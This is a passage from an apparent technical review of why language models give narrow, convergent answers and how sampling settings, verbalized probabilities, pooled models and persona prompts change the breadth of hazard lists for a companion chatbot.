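A hazard list has many entries, so a dominant first answer matters less than the answers that follow. The models agreed on those too. When a model named a condiment other than ketchup, it named mustard 91% of the time. Some common human answers were nearly absent from the models' answers. Oranges were 14% of the students' first answers for a fruit but only 3 of the models' 828. Parikh concludes that a person who consults three assistants is drawing "three samples from nearly the same distribution." In Terwiesch and colleagues' product test, however, pooling ideas from several companies' models did add variety.

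### Newer models

Terwiesch and colleagues repeated their product test on models released up to February 2025. Diversity, measured as one minus the average similarity between ideas, was 0.773 for the students and 0.585 for the original GPT-4. GPT-4o reached 0.679 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.756, close to the students. But o3-mini, one of the newest models in the test, scored only 0.495, because a large share of its ideas were desk organizers.

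Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, found the opposite trend across companies, with different companies' models giving increasingly similar answers. They tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 on Jiang and colleagues' 100 chatbot queries and on a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. They then measured the distance between answers from different companies' models released at around the same time. On the creativity test, the average distance fell from about 0.50 for the oldest models to below 0.40 for the newest. On the chatbot queries, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The trend was downward in all 1,000 repetitions with different selections of models.

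Both trends can be real, because one model's list can become broader while also becoming more like a competitor's. But Patel and colleagues' method may exaggerate the convergence. They embedded each list of unusual uses as a single text, so lists with the same layout and length could look alike even if the uses differed. They also collected only one answer from each model to each prompt.

Parikh's score for how unusual a model's answers are avoids the layout problem. If the other models gave answer *a* a total of *n<sub>a</sub>* times, out of *N* answers of which *V* were distinct, the answer's surprisal is

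$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{n_a + 1}{N + V}$$

measured in bits. Suppose the other models gave 832 answers, of which 790 were "oak," and there were ten distinct trees. "Oak" would score 0.09 bits and a tree that no other model named would score 9.7. A model's overall score is its average over all its answers, and each extra bit means that its answers are half as likely among the other models.

Scores ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional, with the GPT line falling from 2.06 for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude models also became more conventional until the fifth generation, when some became less so. Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98, though Opus 5.5 scored only 1.35. When Parikh compared models only with others of similar size, there was no significant trend across the whole field.

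Reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, also made answers more conventional in 22 of the 25 models that let users turn it off. The average was 1.54 bits with reasoning and 2.10 without. Many current models reason by default.

Product ideas show similar differences between recent models. Deng and colleagues used their category-based score to measure how varied a model's first idea was across separate sessions. GPT-4o scored 8.71 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 9.14, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.22, which roughly doubled the gap between model and people. A team therefore has to measure a model's breadth because it can't infer it from the release date. Carichon and colleagues found that ideas from several companies' models leaned heavily toward digital technology, even when the prompts asked for novelty. Hazard lists with the same lean would favor data breaches and software faults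 over grief or family conflict, but none of these studies tested hazard lists.

### When AI ideas added variety

Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*. More than 800 volunteers from over 40 countries read example ideas, then thought of creative uses for objects such as a tire or a shoe. The examples came from earlier participants, mixed with no, a few or many ChatGPT ideas, and some volunteers saw labels identifying the AI ideas. Volunteers who read many AI ideas produced ideas that differed more from each other, and this variety grew faster during the experiment. Reading only a few AI ideas had no such effect. The AI examples did not make individual ideas more original, according to an automated score that closely tracks human ratings.

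Much of the difference comes from how the studies were designed. The volunteers could not ask ChatGPT for an answer, so they read its ideas and then wrote their own, whereas participants in Lee and Chung's experiments worked with the chatbot and could adopt what it wrote.

The studies also used different comparison groups. Doshi and Hauser compared writers who had AI ideas with writers who worked alone. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' control group, each new participant read the latest answers from others in the group. Those people may have influenced each other toward a few themes, so ChatGPT's ideas may have been the only new material from outside. If that explains the result, any new outside source might have had the same effect.

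A list written by a model could therefore be narrow, but a team could get a more varied one by reading the model's ideas alongside its own. The evidence that reading the model's ideas adds variety comes from one experiment on household objects with GPT-3.5, an old model.

### Where the narrowness comes from

Researchers disagree about which stage of a chatbot's training is responsible for narrow output. Pretraining, on a very large body of text, produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on example answers. Preference training comes next, often followed by reinforcement learning that rewards answers that pass a program's check.

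In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared the stages of post-training directly, using the copies of Olmo 3, an open model, that its developers released after each stage. They drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table gives the change at each stage in percentage points, with the base model's diversity as 100%.

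| Training route | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning version | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Ordinary chat version | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The chat and reasoning versions were trained with the same methods in the same order and ended with about the same diversity, but they lost it at different points in training. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference in timing to the training data. The reasoning version learned from about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models, while the chat version's examples came from more sources. On the Vendi Score, the base model's 16 answers counted as about 3.4 distinct ones, and the finished models' as about 1.8.

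The finished models' wording stayed at least as varied as the base model's. In creative writing, the reasoning version used a wider range of phrases than the base model, but its stories became much more alike in meaning. Someone skimming a hazard list could easily mistake varied wording for breadth. The reasoning version's diversity fell most on contested questions of value, by almost 80%. This is a bad sign for hazards such as attachment to a chatbot, which only some people regard as a harm.

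But a base model is a poor substitute. A model acting as judge preferred the finished versions' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Some of the lost diversity also came from wrong answers. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions.

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) traces this narrowness to pretraining. When the base version of Llama 3.1 completed the sentence "Here is a metaphor about time: time is," it gave varied answers, from a rubber band to a worm. With "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same sentence, 87% of the answers were a river. The base model already had a dominant answer, and an assistant-style opening was enough to bring it out.

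Fortier and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on about a thousand examples. Adding one example that used the model's favorite metaphor for a topic raised that metaphor's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. One example that compared time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model adopted such odd metaphors only after five to seven copies. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies existing preferences but does not introduce new ones. They tested five topics on one small model.

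Parikh's measurements partly support them. In 56% to 68% of categories, base models already ranked the answer most common across all 105 models first among about six candidates, compared with 17% by chance. In Olmo 3.1, supervised fine-tuning then raised the share of answers matching the common one from 23% to 54%, and later stages changed little. But its base version never answered "serendipity" in 199 attempts, and after fine-tuning that was its most common answer, at 14%. Word frequency alone does not explain the preferred answers either, since the most common answer was the most frequent word in only 14 of the 96 categories. For example, potatoes appear in text more often than carrots, yet only 4 of 828 answers named the potato as a vegetable.

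Other evidence suggests that preference training narrows what models produce. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Liu, who found that supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. After preference training, all of a model's answers had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions on one test. Karouzos and colleagues' table suggests that these accounts are compatible, since preference training can only remove the variety that earlier stages have left.

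Preference training would narrow a model's answers even if it learned only from people. Suppose people give answer *y* with probability *p(y)* and raters give it a score *r(y)*. Training that favors highly rated answers moves the model toward

$$q_\lambda(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\,e^{\lambda r(y')}}$$

where *λ* sets how much the ratings count. When *λ* is 0, the model matches what people write. In an invented example, half of people name privacy as the main danger of a companion chatbot, 30% name dependence and 20% name grief when the service closes, and raters score these answers 2, 1 and 0. With *λ* at 1, the shares become 78%, 17% and 4%. Grief goes from one answer in five to about one in 24, although every answer came from a person, and the effective number of answers falls from 2.8 to 1.9.

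*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) trained models only on answers that people had written. In all four settings, models trained with more weight on preferred answers predicted preferences better than models trained on the same data with equal weights, but they assigned lower probability to other human answers.

Raters' preferences make the narrowing worse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes evidence that annotators favor answers a base model is likely to produce, even over equally correct alternatives. Collecting more ratings does not remove this bias. Narrowing is not inevitable, though, and the same paper reports that the output of some fine-tuned models is more varied than the text it should match.

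Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and 25 people compare each of 500 pairs of answers. Reward models, like the model judges, predicted people's ratings much less well when people disagreed about an answer or rated several answers about equally. If a reward model scores one of two equally good hazard lists higher, training will push toward that list even though it is no better. They did not test whether the more typical list gets the higher score, so that part of the argument rests on the evidence about annotators.

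These causes also help explain why different companies' models give similar answers. The models learn from much of the same public text and from each other's output. Olmo's fine-tuning examples came from models by OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Jiang and colleagues list shared data and model-written text as possible causes but could not test them, because most companies keep their training details secret.

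### Can models only recombine?

Another possible explanation for narrow lists is that a language model can only rearrange what is in its training text. In Parikh's comparison, someone in the student survey had also given 92% of the models' favorite answers. This fits the explanation, but tasks such as naming a tree leave little room for invention.

Terwiesch and colleagues asked potential customers how new each product seemed compared with others they had seen. The students' ideas averaged 40.6% of the maximum score, and GPT-4's averaged 36.7%, or 36.1% after it had seen examples. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the researchers had not asked GPT-4 for novel ideas.

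AI proofs from 2026 are much stronger evidence against the claim. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

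A model can produce new mathematics and still write narrow hazard lists, because someone searching for a proof can check each attempt, discard the failures and keep going, while a plain request for hazards produces one list of ordinary length. A narrow default list is therefore poor evidence of what a longer search could find. But success in mathematics doesn't show that a longer search would find every serious hazard, since no program can check a list for hazards that nobody has thought of.

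Many missing hazards, though, can be found by combining familiar facts. For example, people mourn relationships and companies discontinue products, so people may grieve when a companion service closes.

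## Sampling more widely: temperature, volume and several models

A hazard missing from a model's first list may appear on a later one, so a team can keep its request the same and change how it samples answers. It can ask more times, raise the temperature to make unlikely words more probable, ask for several answers at once, or send the request to several companies' models. How much these methods help depends on how unevenly the model spreads its answers over the possible hazards.

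### What more draws can find

Suppose a team opens a fresh session for each draw, and each draw names one hazard. If *π<sub>h</sub>* is the chance that a draw names hazard *h*, the chance that *n* draws all miss it is (1 − *π<sub>h</sub>*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The expected number of distinct hazards is the sum of the chances of finding each one:

$$E[D_n] = \sum_{h} \left[1 - (1 - \pi_h)^n\right]$$

In an invented example, a model can name 50 hazards of the companion chatbot. Five familiar hazards each have a 19% chance of being named per draw, and the other 45 share the remaining 5%, or about 0.11% each. After 100 draws, the team has almost certainly seen all five familiar hazards. Each of the other 45 has about a 10.5% chance of having appeared, so the team sees 4.7 of them on average, for a total of just under 10 hazards.

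| Draws | Five hazards take 95% | All 50 equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 9.7 | 43.4 |
| 1,000 | 35.2 | 50.0 |

Both models can name the same 50 hazards, so the difference between the columns comes only from how concentrated each model's answers are. More draws make up for this, but slowly. A team that wanted a 95% chance of seeing one particular rare hazard would need to draw and read about 2,700 answers. Of 1,000 answers, about 950 would repeat the familiar five hazards, and 30 other hazards would be scattered among the remaining 50 or so.

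Terwiesch and colleagues measured how well increasing numbers of GPT-4o's product ideas covered the 200 student ideas. As the number of model ideas rose from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from a student idea to the nearest model idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478 and was still falling. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711.

They describe this as almost reaching human-level coverage, which seems generous. Two student ideas chosen at random were about 0.77 apart, and even after 1,000 tries the model's nearest idea was, on average, about 60% of that distance away. A better comparison would be how close a second group of students came to the first group's ideas, but the main results do not include this comparison. The formula predicts the slow fall in the maximum when some ideas are very improbable.

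The formula assumes separate sessions. Within a single list, a model's earlier answers are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, tested both approaches on open-ended chatbot questions, collecting 50 answers to each question from 18 open models. When they asked for one answer at a time, a model picked at random gave 13.7 distinct answers on average. When they asked it to list every answer it could think of, it gave 27.8. Terwiesch and colleagues also got much less variety from sessions that each produced one idea.

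With long lists, average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 on a scale of 1 to 10, and answers further down a list scored worse and varied more. A reward model assigned those scores, and reward models may score unusual answers too low, so the true drop may be smaller. The drop also matters less for hazards than for most tasks, because a reviewer can reject a weak entry in a few seconds.

### Temperature acts on words

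Raising the temperature looks like a cheaper way to flatten the distribution. If it acted on whole ideas, a temperature of 2 would replace each hazard's probability with its square root, then rescale the results to total 100%. In the invented example, the combined share of the familiar five would fall from 95% to 59%, and 100 draws would produce about 32 different hazards instead of 10.

But a model applies temperature to each word as it writes. At any point in a sentence, a few words make sense and tens of thousands do not. Each senseless word has a tiny probability, but flattening raises all of them at once. Suppose ten sensible words share 99.9% of the probability equally and 50,000 senseless ones share the last 0.1%:

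| Temperature | Chance of a senseless word at each step | Chance of at least one in a 20-word entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 1.2 | 1.3% | 23% |
| 1.5 | 15% | 96% |
| 2 | 69% | over 99.9% |

Much of the variety that survives is in how entries are worded, because only a few of the words in an entry determine which hazard it describes. A higher temperature makes a model alternate more often between "hackers" and "thieves", for example, but the hazard is the same privacy leak either way.

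In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked Olmo 3 for sequences of random digits, a task in which every valid sequence should be equally likely. They calculated the model's probability for each sequence at a range of temperatures. Higher temperatures moved some probability toward rare valid sequences but more toward invalid output, and this trade-off got worse as the sequences got longer.

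The researchers proved a limit for an idealized model whose word probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next. Let *m* be the number of points in a text where more than one next word would be valid. If the temperature is low enough to keep almost all output valid, the share of the possible diversity that remains is at most about

$$\text{Div} \lesssim 2^{-m}$$

where diversity is the effective number of valid texts divided by the number of valid texts. The factor of two arises because a curve steep enough to suppress the first invalid word also makes the best valid word far more likely than the second best. With ten such points, at most about 0.1% of the diversity remains. The limit counts texts, though, and thousands of texts can describe the same hazard, so a hazard list would lose much less.

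Temperature also has a modest effect in experiments with ordinary chatbots. Terwiesch and colleagues ran GPT-4o at three temperatures. The diversity of its product ideas rose from 0.618 at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely word, to 0.679 at temperature 1, but the students' ideas were still much more diverse. The output was occasionally nonsense at 1 and often unstable above 1.

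Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, went further, testing temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0. They had GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5 write metaphors in the roles of the participants in their experiment. Variety rose with temperature, then leveled off at an average similarity to the centroid (lower is more diverse) of about 0.50. The least varied human group, people who took their ideas from an AI, scored about 0.46, and people working alone scored 0.40 to 0.42. Only GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 2.0 was more varied than the plateau, and 14.3% of the words it wrote at that setting were gibberish. Metaphors are a hard test because models rely heavily on a few of them, so the gap for hazards could be smaller.

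Raising the temperature is unlikely to produce a hazard that the model almost never names. If the chance of naming it is one in a billion per draw, a thousand draws would find it about one time in a million. Even if a temperature of 2 acted on whole ideas instead of single tokens, a thousand draws would have less than a 1% chance of finding it.

### Cutting off the unlikely words

Most systems limit nonsense by removing unlikely words before each draw. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely words. Top-p keeps the smallest group of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95%. Min-p, a newer rule, keeps every word whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top word's.

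All three can remove a hazard completely. In the first section's example at a temperature of 1, "privacy" had a probability of 70.5%, "dependence" 25.9% and "grief" 3.5%. Top-p at 95% would keep the first two words and delete "grief." Min-p at 0.1 would delete it too, because 3.5% is less than a tenth of 70.5%. Once deleted, it would never appear, however many samples were drawn. Anyone collecting hazards through a company's programming interface should check these settings before concluding that a model has no information about a hazard.

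Min-p's developers presented it in 2025 as a way to get output that is both creative and coherent at high temperatures. Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues responded that year with a critique, *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*. Such disputes are hard to settle partly because each sampling rule works best at a different temperature, so a comparison at a single temperature can favor the rule best suited to that temperature.

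Banayeeanzade and colleagues dealt with this by trying each rule at many temperatures and cutoffs and reporting the most diverse result that was at least 80% valid. On an embedding measure, top-k scored 0.33, min-p 0.29, top-p 0.25 and temperature with no cutoff 0.25. The spread around each figure was 0.11 or more, so these results do not show that min-p is a real improvement. Diversity rose to 0.40 when the researchers restricted the model's first two tokens to ones that a judge had marked as valid. The model therefore had other good continuations available that the ordinary rules were missing.

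This happens because good and bad words are mixed together in the model's ranking, so a loose cutoff lets in nonsense and a tight one throws out good alternatives. Larger models ranked the words only slightly better. Even a perfect ranking would not be enough. When Llama 3.1 8B had to name a random US state, it ranked the valid words above all others, and a cutoff set to the number of valid words could produce every state evenly. The ordinary cutoff rules could not find where the valid words ended, and for hazards nobody knows how many valid words there are.

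Another approach uses a high temperature only when the model chooses the idea. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes a two-step version, which it uses as a point of comparison. The model writes a short plan at a temperature of 1.2, and a second call turns the plan into a full answer at the ordinary temperature. In the invented example above, a 20-word entry written at 1.2 has a 23% chance of containing a senseless word, compared with 4% for a three-word plan. For a hazard list, the plan could be a phrase such as "grief at shutdown."

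### Asking for answers with probabilities

Preference training may have an effect much like lowering the temperature, but on whole answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, start from raters' preference for typical text. They write the rating of answer *y* as its true usefulness *u(y)* plus a bonus, *α* log *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*), where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the base model's probability. With this rating, the previous section's formula for preference training becomes

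$$p^*(y) \propto p_0(y)^{\,1 + \alpha\lambda}\; e^{\,\lambda u(y)}$$

where *λ* again sets how much the ratings count. Among equally useful answers, this is the same as a temperature of 1/(1 + *αλ*). If *αλ* is 1, the exponent is 2 and the temperature is one half. A base model that gave five familiar hazards 59% of the probability would then give them 95%, and 100 draws would find 10 hazards instead of 32.

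To measure this preference, the researchers collected 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful.

One remedy, verbalized sampling, is to ask the model for several answers and the probability of each. A model asked for one joke about coffee tends to produce the same joke each time. Asking for five jokes and their probabilities leads it to describe a range of jokes, which usually includes some less typical ones.

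The researchers tested about ten models on poems, stories and jokes, with 30 answers to each prompt. The table shows average diversity, on a scale where 100 means the answers have nothing in common.

| Task | One answer per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

The paper's headline claim, that the method makes creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, comes from comparing the last column with the first. Compared with a plain list of five, the gain is 6% to 20%. These smaller figures are the relevant ones for hazard lists, because someone who wants a hazard list is already asking for a list.

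Human readers saw a somewhat larger benefit in two of the three tasks. They rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). For stories, the plain list scored 2.76, about the same as single answers at 2.74, and adding probabilities raised the score to 3.06. For jokes, most of the gain came from the plain list, which scored 2.93 compared with 1.83 for single answers. Adding probabilities raised that to 3.01. Quality, as judged by another model, fell by 0.9 to 2.8 points out of 100.

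A team can also ask the model only for answers with a stated probability below some threshold. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that variety increased as the threshold fell in tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash. This could help with hazards, since asking only for those with a stated probability under 1% discourages the model from starting with privacy again. But the stated probability is just text that the model writes, and it does not measure how often the model would name the hazard or how likely the harm is.

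Other work supports the observation that models describe a wider range than they produce. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a model choosing one travel destination at a time picked very few different ones, at both a low and an ordinary temperature. When it stated probabilities for a set of destinations, it covered almost the same number at a temperature of 0.2 (35) as at 1.0 (34). In *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine thinking, ten repeated runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro gave nearly the same answer each time. In most of the experiments, the model's stated estimate of how people would respond was closer than those runs to what people did.

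Liu and colleagues found that asking for probabilities along with a list of all possible answers did not give better lists than asking for the list alone. They measured diversity coverage, which is the total quality score of the distinct answers divided by the best possible score for that many answers.

| Model | Answers | List everything | List everything, with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 11.0% | 8.7% |
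| GPT-4o | 200 | 24.8% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 200 | 26.1% | 23.8% |

With the original paper's style of prompt, GPT-4o scored 7.3% at 50 answers with or without probabilities. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B are old models, and Zhang and colleagues found that more capable models gained more from the method, so it might work better on current models. A team can test both prompts on the model it uses in a few minutes. Asking for a long list is the safer default until someone shows that the method improves hazard lists.

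*Sample What You Say* (2026) describes several related methods, such as having the model write a random string before it answers, varying superficial features of the prompt, or letting the model accept or reject proposed draws. Much of this work aims to make a model follow a stated distribution, for example by making a simulated coin come up heads half the time. A hazard list has no target distribution and only needs to include each important hazard at least once.

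### Pooling several companies' models

Pooling means merging lists that several models made separately. Terwiesch and colleagues collected 2,000 product ideas from each of four companies' models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and drew 25 at random from each model's ideas. The pool's diversity was 0.763, compared with 0.756 for the best single model, GPT-4 Turbo, and 0.773 for the students. The difference between the pool and the students was not statistically significant.

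Artificial Hivemind found that different companies' models gave similar answers, which seems to conflict with this result. Both can be true because pooling can still add variety if ideas from different models are less alike than ideas from the same model, even when all the models are more alike than people are. A set of 100 ideas contains 4,950 pairs, and in 1,200 of this pool's pairs, both ideas came from the same model. The four models' separate scores average about 0.736, so the pairs from different models must have averaged about 0.77 for the whole pool to reach 0.763. That is roughly the distance between two students' ideas. In the Hivemind data, too, answers from different models tended to be somewhat less alike than repeated answers from one model.

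Average distance does not show how many hazards a pool covers, though. That depends on how far the models' favorites overlap. Suppose four models each give 95% of their probability to five favorite hazards out of 50, as in the earlier example, and the team divides its draws equally among them:

| The models' favorites | Distinct hazards, 100 draws | Distinct hazards, 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| All five the same | 9.7 | 35.2 |
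| Four the same, one different | 12.4 | 36.2 |
| All five different | 23.1 | 40.1 |

Pooling helps most when the team draws few answers and the models' most likely answers differ. The benefit is small when those answers mostly overlap, as Parikh's one-word answers suggest they often do. Pooling also adds almost no cost, because the team would have paid for the same number of draws from one model. A hazard to which all four models give almost no probability is still missing from every row.

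Adding models does not keep helping if the total number of answers stays the same. In a small test on ten questions, Liu and colleagues divided 50 answers among different numbers of randomly chosen models. The number of distinct answers rose from 35.9 with one model to 39.1 with five, then fell to 36.6 with all 18. When they chose the best models for each question in hindsight, two worked best, and they conclude that using more than two does not improve diversity.

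The fall probably happens because a model avoids repeating its own earlier entries but cannot see other models' lists. When 18 models write about three answers each, many give the same obvious three. A team should therefore ask a few models for long lists rather than many models for short ones.

Choosing those models in advance is difficult. In the same study, the best model varied by question. Always using the model with the best average gave diversity coverage of 23.8%, while using the best one for each question would have given 33.0%. A program trained to predict the best model reached 26.3%. Newer models were not clearly better. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each gave between 23 and 27 distinct answers out of 50, and none was best on every question.

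Changing the language a model works in is another way to get more varied ideas from the same question. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that having a model reason in different languages raised the limit on how varied its answers could become as more samples were drawn, and widened its coverage of cultural knowledge and values. Dong and Yakura saw a similar gain when models playing non-native English speakers wrote in those speakers' languages and then translated the result, though the models' metaphors still varied less than any human group's. For a companion chatbot sold in many countries, this approach might bring up hazards that involve family expectations or local law, but neither study looked at hazards.

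Pooling may also become less useful over time. The newest model in Terwiesch and colleagues' pool dates from February 2025, and Patel and colleagues found that different companies' models have kept growing more alike since then. A team can check its own pool by counting the hazards that only one model named. If there are almost none, the models may have found every hazard or may all favor the same ones, and sampling them more cannot distinguish these two cases.

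## Changing the prompt: personas, simulated stakeholders and constraints

Drawing more answers is unlikely to turn up a hazard that a model almost never names. Changing the prompt can help more, because the model's probabilities depend on its whole input. In persona prompting, the user tells the model to answer as a particular kind of person. A model answering as a widow who talks to a companion chatbot every evening may put grief near the top of its list, even if it rarely mentions grief in reply to a plain request.

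In the earlier example of a model that could name 50 hazards, 100 draws had a 10.5% chance of finding any particular rare one. If five of those draws used personas that each had a 20% chance of naming that hazard, the chance of finding it at least once would rise to about 70%.

Prompting with personas works only if some of them lead the model toward the missing hazard. If a hundred personas all worried about privacy, grief would appear in the lists as rarely as before, so much depends on which personas a team picks.

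### Where sessions start and how they narrow

Deng and colleagues argue that a model's ideas converge because it fixates on a session's early ideas and because it lacks what they call knowledge partitioning. Each person knows a different small part of what people collectively know, so different people start a task from different places. Asked for a fitness product, a birdwatcher might propose a hiking app that plans routes around migrating birds. A model learns from the writing of millions of people but merges it into a single set of probabilities, so every new session starts from much the same place.

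To test this, they collected ideas for fitness products from 99 people and from 99 GPT-4o sessions for each kind of prompt. Each person or session gave ten ideas one at a time, with the earlier ideas in view. One set of sessions got a plain request. In a second set, each session got one of 99 fitness-industry innovators as a persona, such as a co-founder of the exercise-bike company Peloton. A third set got "ordinary" personas, picked at random from a public collection of more than 200,000. Most had nothing to do with fitness, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding and an award-winning ink chemist.

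A model then sorted every idea by fitness goal, psychological need and type of product, using 28 categories that allow 810 combinations. In random groups of ten, people's first ideas covered 14.3 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for the plain sessions, 12.3 for the innovators and 14.1 for the ordinary personas.

Ordinary personas therefore made the sessions' starting points as varied as people's, but they worsened fixation. Each further idea added about 1.02 new categories for people and for plain sessions, but only 0.88 for sessions with ordinary personas. A persona stays in the model's input for the whole session, so it influences the tenth idea as well as the first.

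To reduce fixation, the researchers tried a form of chain-of-thought prompting that had the model work in steps. It wrote ten short titles, revised them to be bolder and more different from each other, and then described each idea. This raised the number of new categories per idea from 1.02 to 1.35 without a persona and from 0.88 to 1.07 with an ordinary persona. When another 83 people followed similar steps, their ideas did not become more varied.

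The table shows how many of the 810 combinations each prompt reached with up to 990 ideas. The 99 people reached 208.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 89 | 63 | 68 |
| Step by step | 162 | 135 | 144 |
| Innovator personas | 164 | 196 | 172 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 215 | 198 |
| Ordinary personas, step by step | 264 | 274 | 263 |

Combining ordinary personas with the step-by-step prompt beat the people by 26% to 32% on the category measure, on all three models. But the people did better when Deng and colleagues used embeddings to measure how far each idea was from the average of the others, scoring 11.6 against 10.1 to 11.3 for the combined prompt. Deng and colleagues trust the categories more, because embeddings react to wording and the ranking of the prompts barely changed when a second model did the sorting.

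The choice between ordinary and famous personas matters less on newer models. On GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the narrowest starting points in plain sessions, ordinary and famous personas produced equally varied first ideas. Ordinary personas still produced more combinations overall, and they take less work because nobody has to choose them.

Besides adding steps, the step-by-step prompt had the model plan all ten ideas together instead of writing them one by one. When GPT-4o only revised ideas it had already written one at a time, the gains were much smaller. With 83 sessions per prompt, plain sessions went from 85 combinations to 103, compared with 152 for the full procedure, and persona sessions went from 190 to 203, compared with 240. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from planning short titles together, so a team that asks a model to "make this list more varied" after it has written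 the list will probably gain less.

A team can run the same two checks on its own hazard lists. If the first entries from twenty personas are nearly all privacy leaks, the personas are too alike. If the first entries differ but each session stays on its opening subject, the team should ask for a list of short titles before any descriptions.

### Eight prompts on one task

Terwiesch and colleagues compared eight ways of prompting GPT-4o on their student-product task and scored 100 ideas from each on the same diversity scale as before.

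| Method | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students, for comparison | 0.773 |
| Random personas | 0.757 |
| Problem picked by a person, solution by the model | 0.739 |
| Random constraints | 0.735 |
| Step by step | 0.698 |
| Random Shakespeare sonnet before the request | 0.686 |
| Plain request | 0.679 |
| "Make it bolder," twice | 0.575 |
| 100 separate sessions with one idea each | 0.452 |

Each of 20 sessions used a different student persona, such as a nursing student who works night shifts. Adding sonnets to the prompt barely helped, so random text is not enough. Terwiesch and colleagues suggest that the added variety may have to connect to the task, but most of the personas that Deng and colleagues used had no connection to fitness and still worked well. A persona may help because, unlike a sonnet, it gives the model someone with needs to design for.

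For the human-picked problems, the model identified the problem a student's idea solved and proposed ten other products for the same problem. The researchers kept one of the ten at random. This score may reflect the students more than the model, because the students had already chosen a wide range of problems. The method is also hard to apply to hazards, because a hazard is itself a problem and a team that supplied the problems would already have written most of the list.

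Separate sessions came last because each one draws from the same probabilities without access to the others' output. A team that uses personas should therefore ask each one to list several worries rather than name only its biggest.

The "bolder" prompt failed for a similar reason. The model rewrote each of 100 ideas twice without seeing the other 99, and many of the new versions ended up with the same supposedly bold features, especially scents. Similarly, if a team asks a model to make each entry in a hazard list more alarming, a drained battery and a tactless reply might both turn into stories about suicide.

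### When personas did not help

Personas did not increase variety in every dataset. A study of recycling ideas by Léonard Boussioux and colleagues tested prompts with no persona, a random persona or an expert persona. Terwiesch and colleagues used recycling ideas from this study when they compared unmet needs and solutions from people and GPT-4. Either a person kept asking the same session for a different idea, or each idea came from a separate session. The table gives the average similarity between ideas, so lower numbers mean more variety.

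| Task and procedure | No persona | Random persona | Expert persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs, one session | 0.465 | 0.560 | 0.448 |
| Needs, separate sessions | 0.582 | 0.642 | 0.568 |
| Solutions, one session | 0.562 | 0.620 | 0.559 |
| Solutions, separate sessions | 0.596 | 0.678 | 0.618 |

Random personas made the ideas more alike in all four comparisons, and expert personas made little difference. People's ideas were far more varied than the models' ideas under any of these prompts. Dong and Yakura's metaphor experiment is also evidence against personas, since its models played real participants and still varied less than people did.

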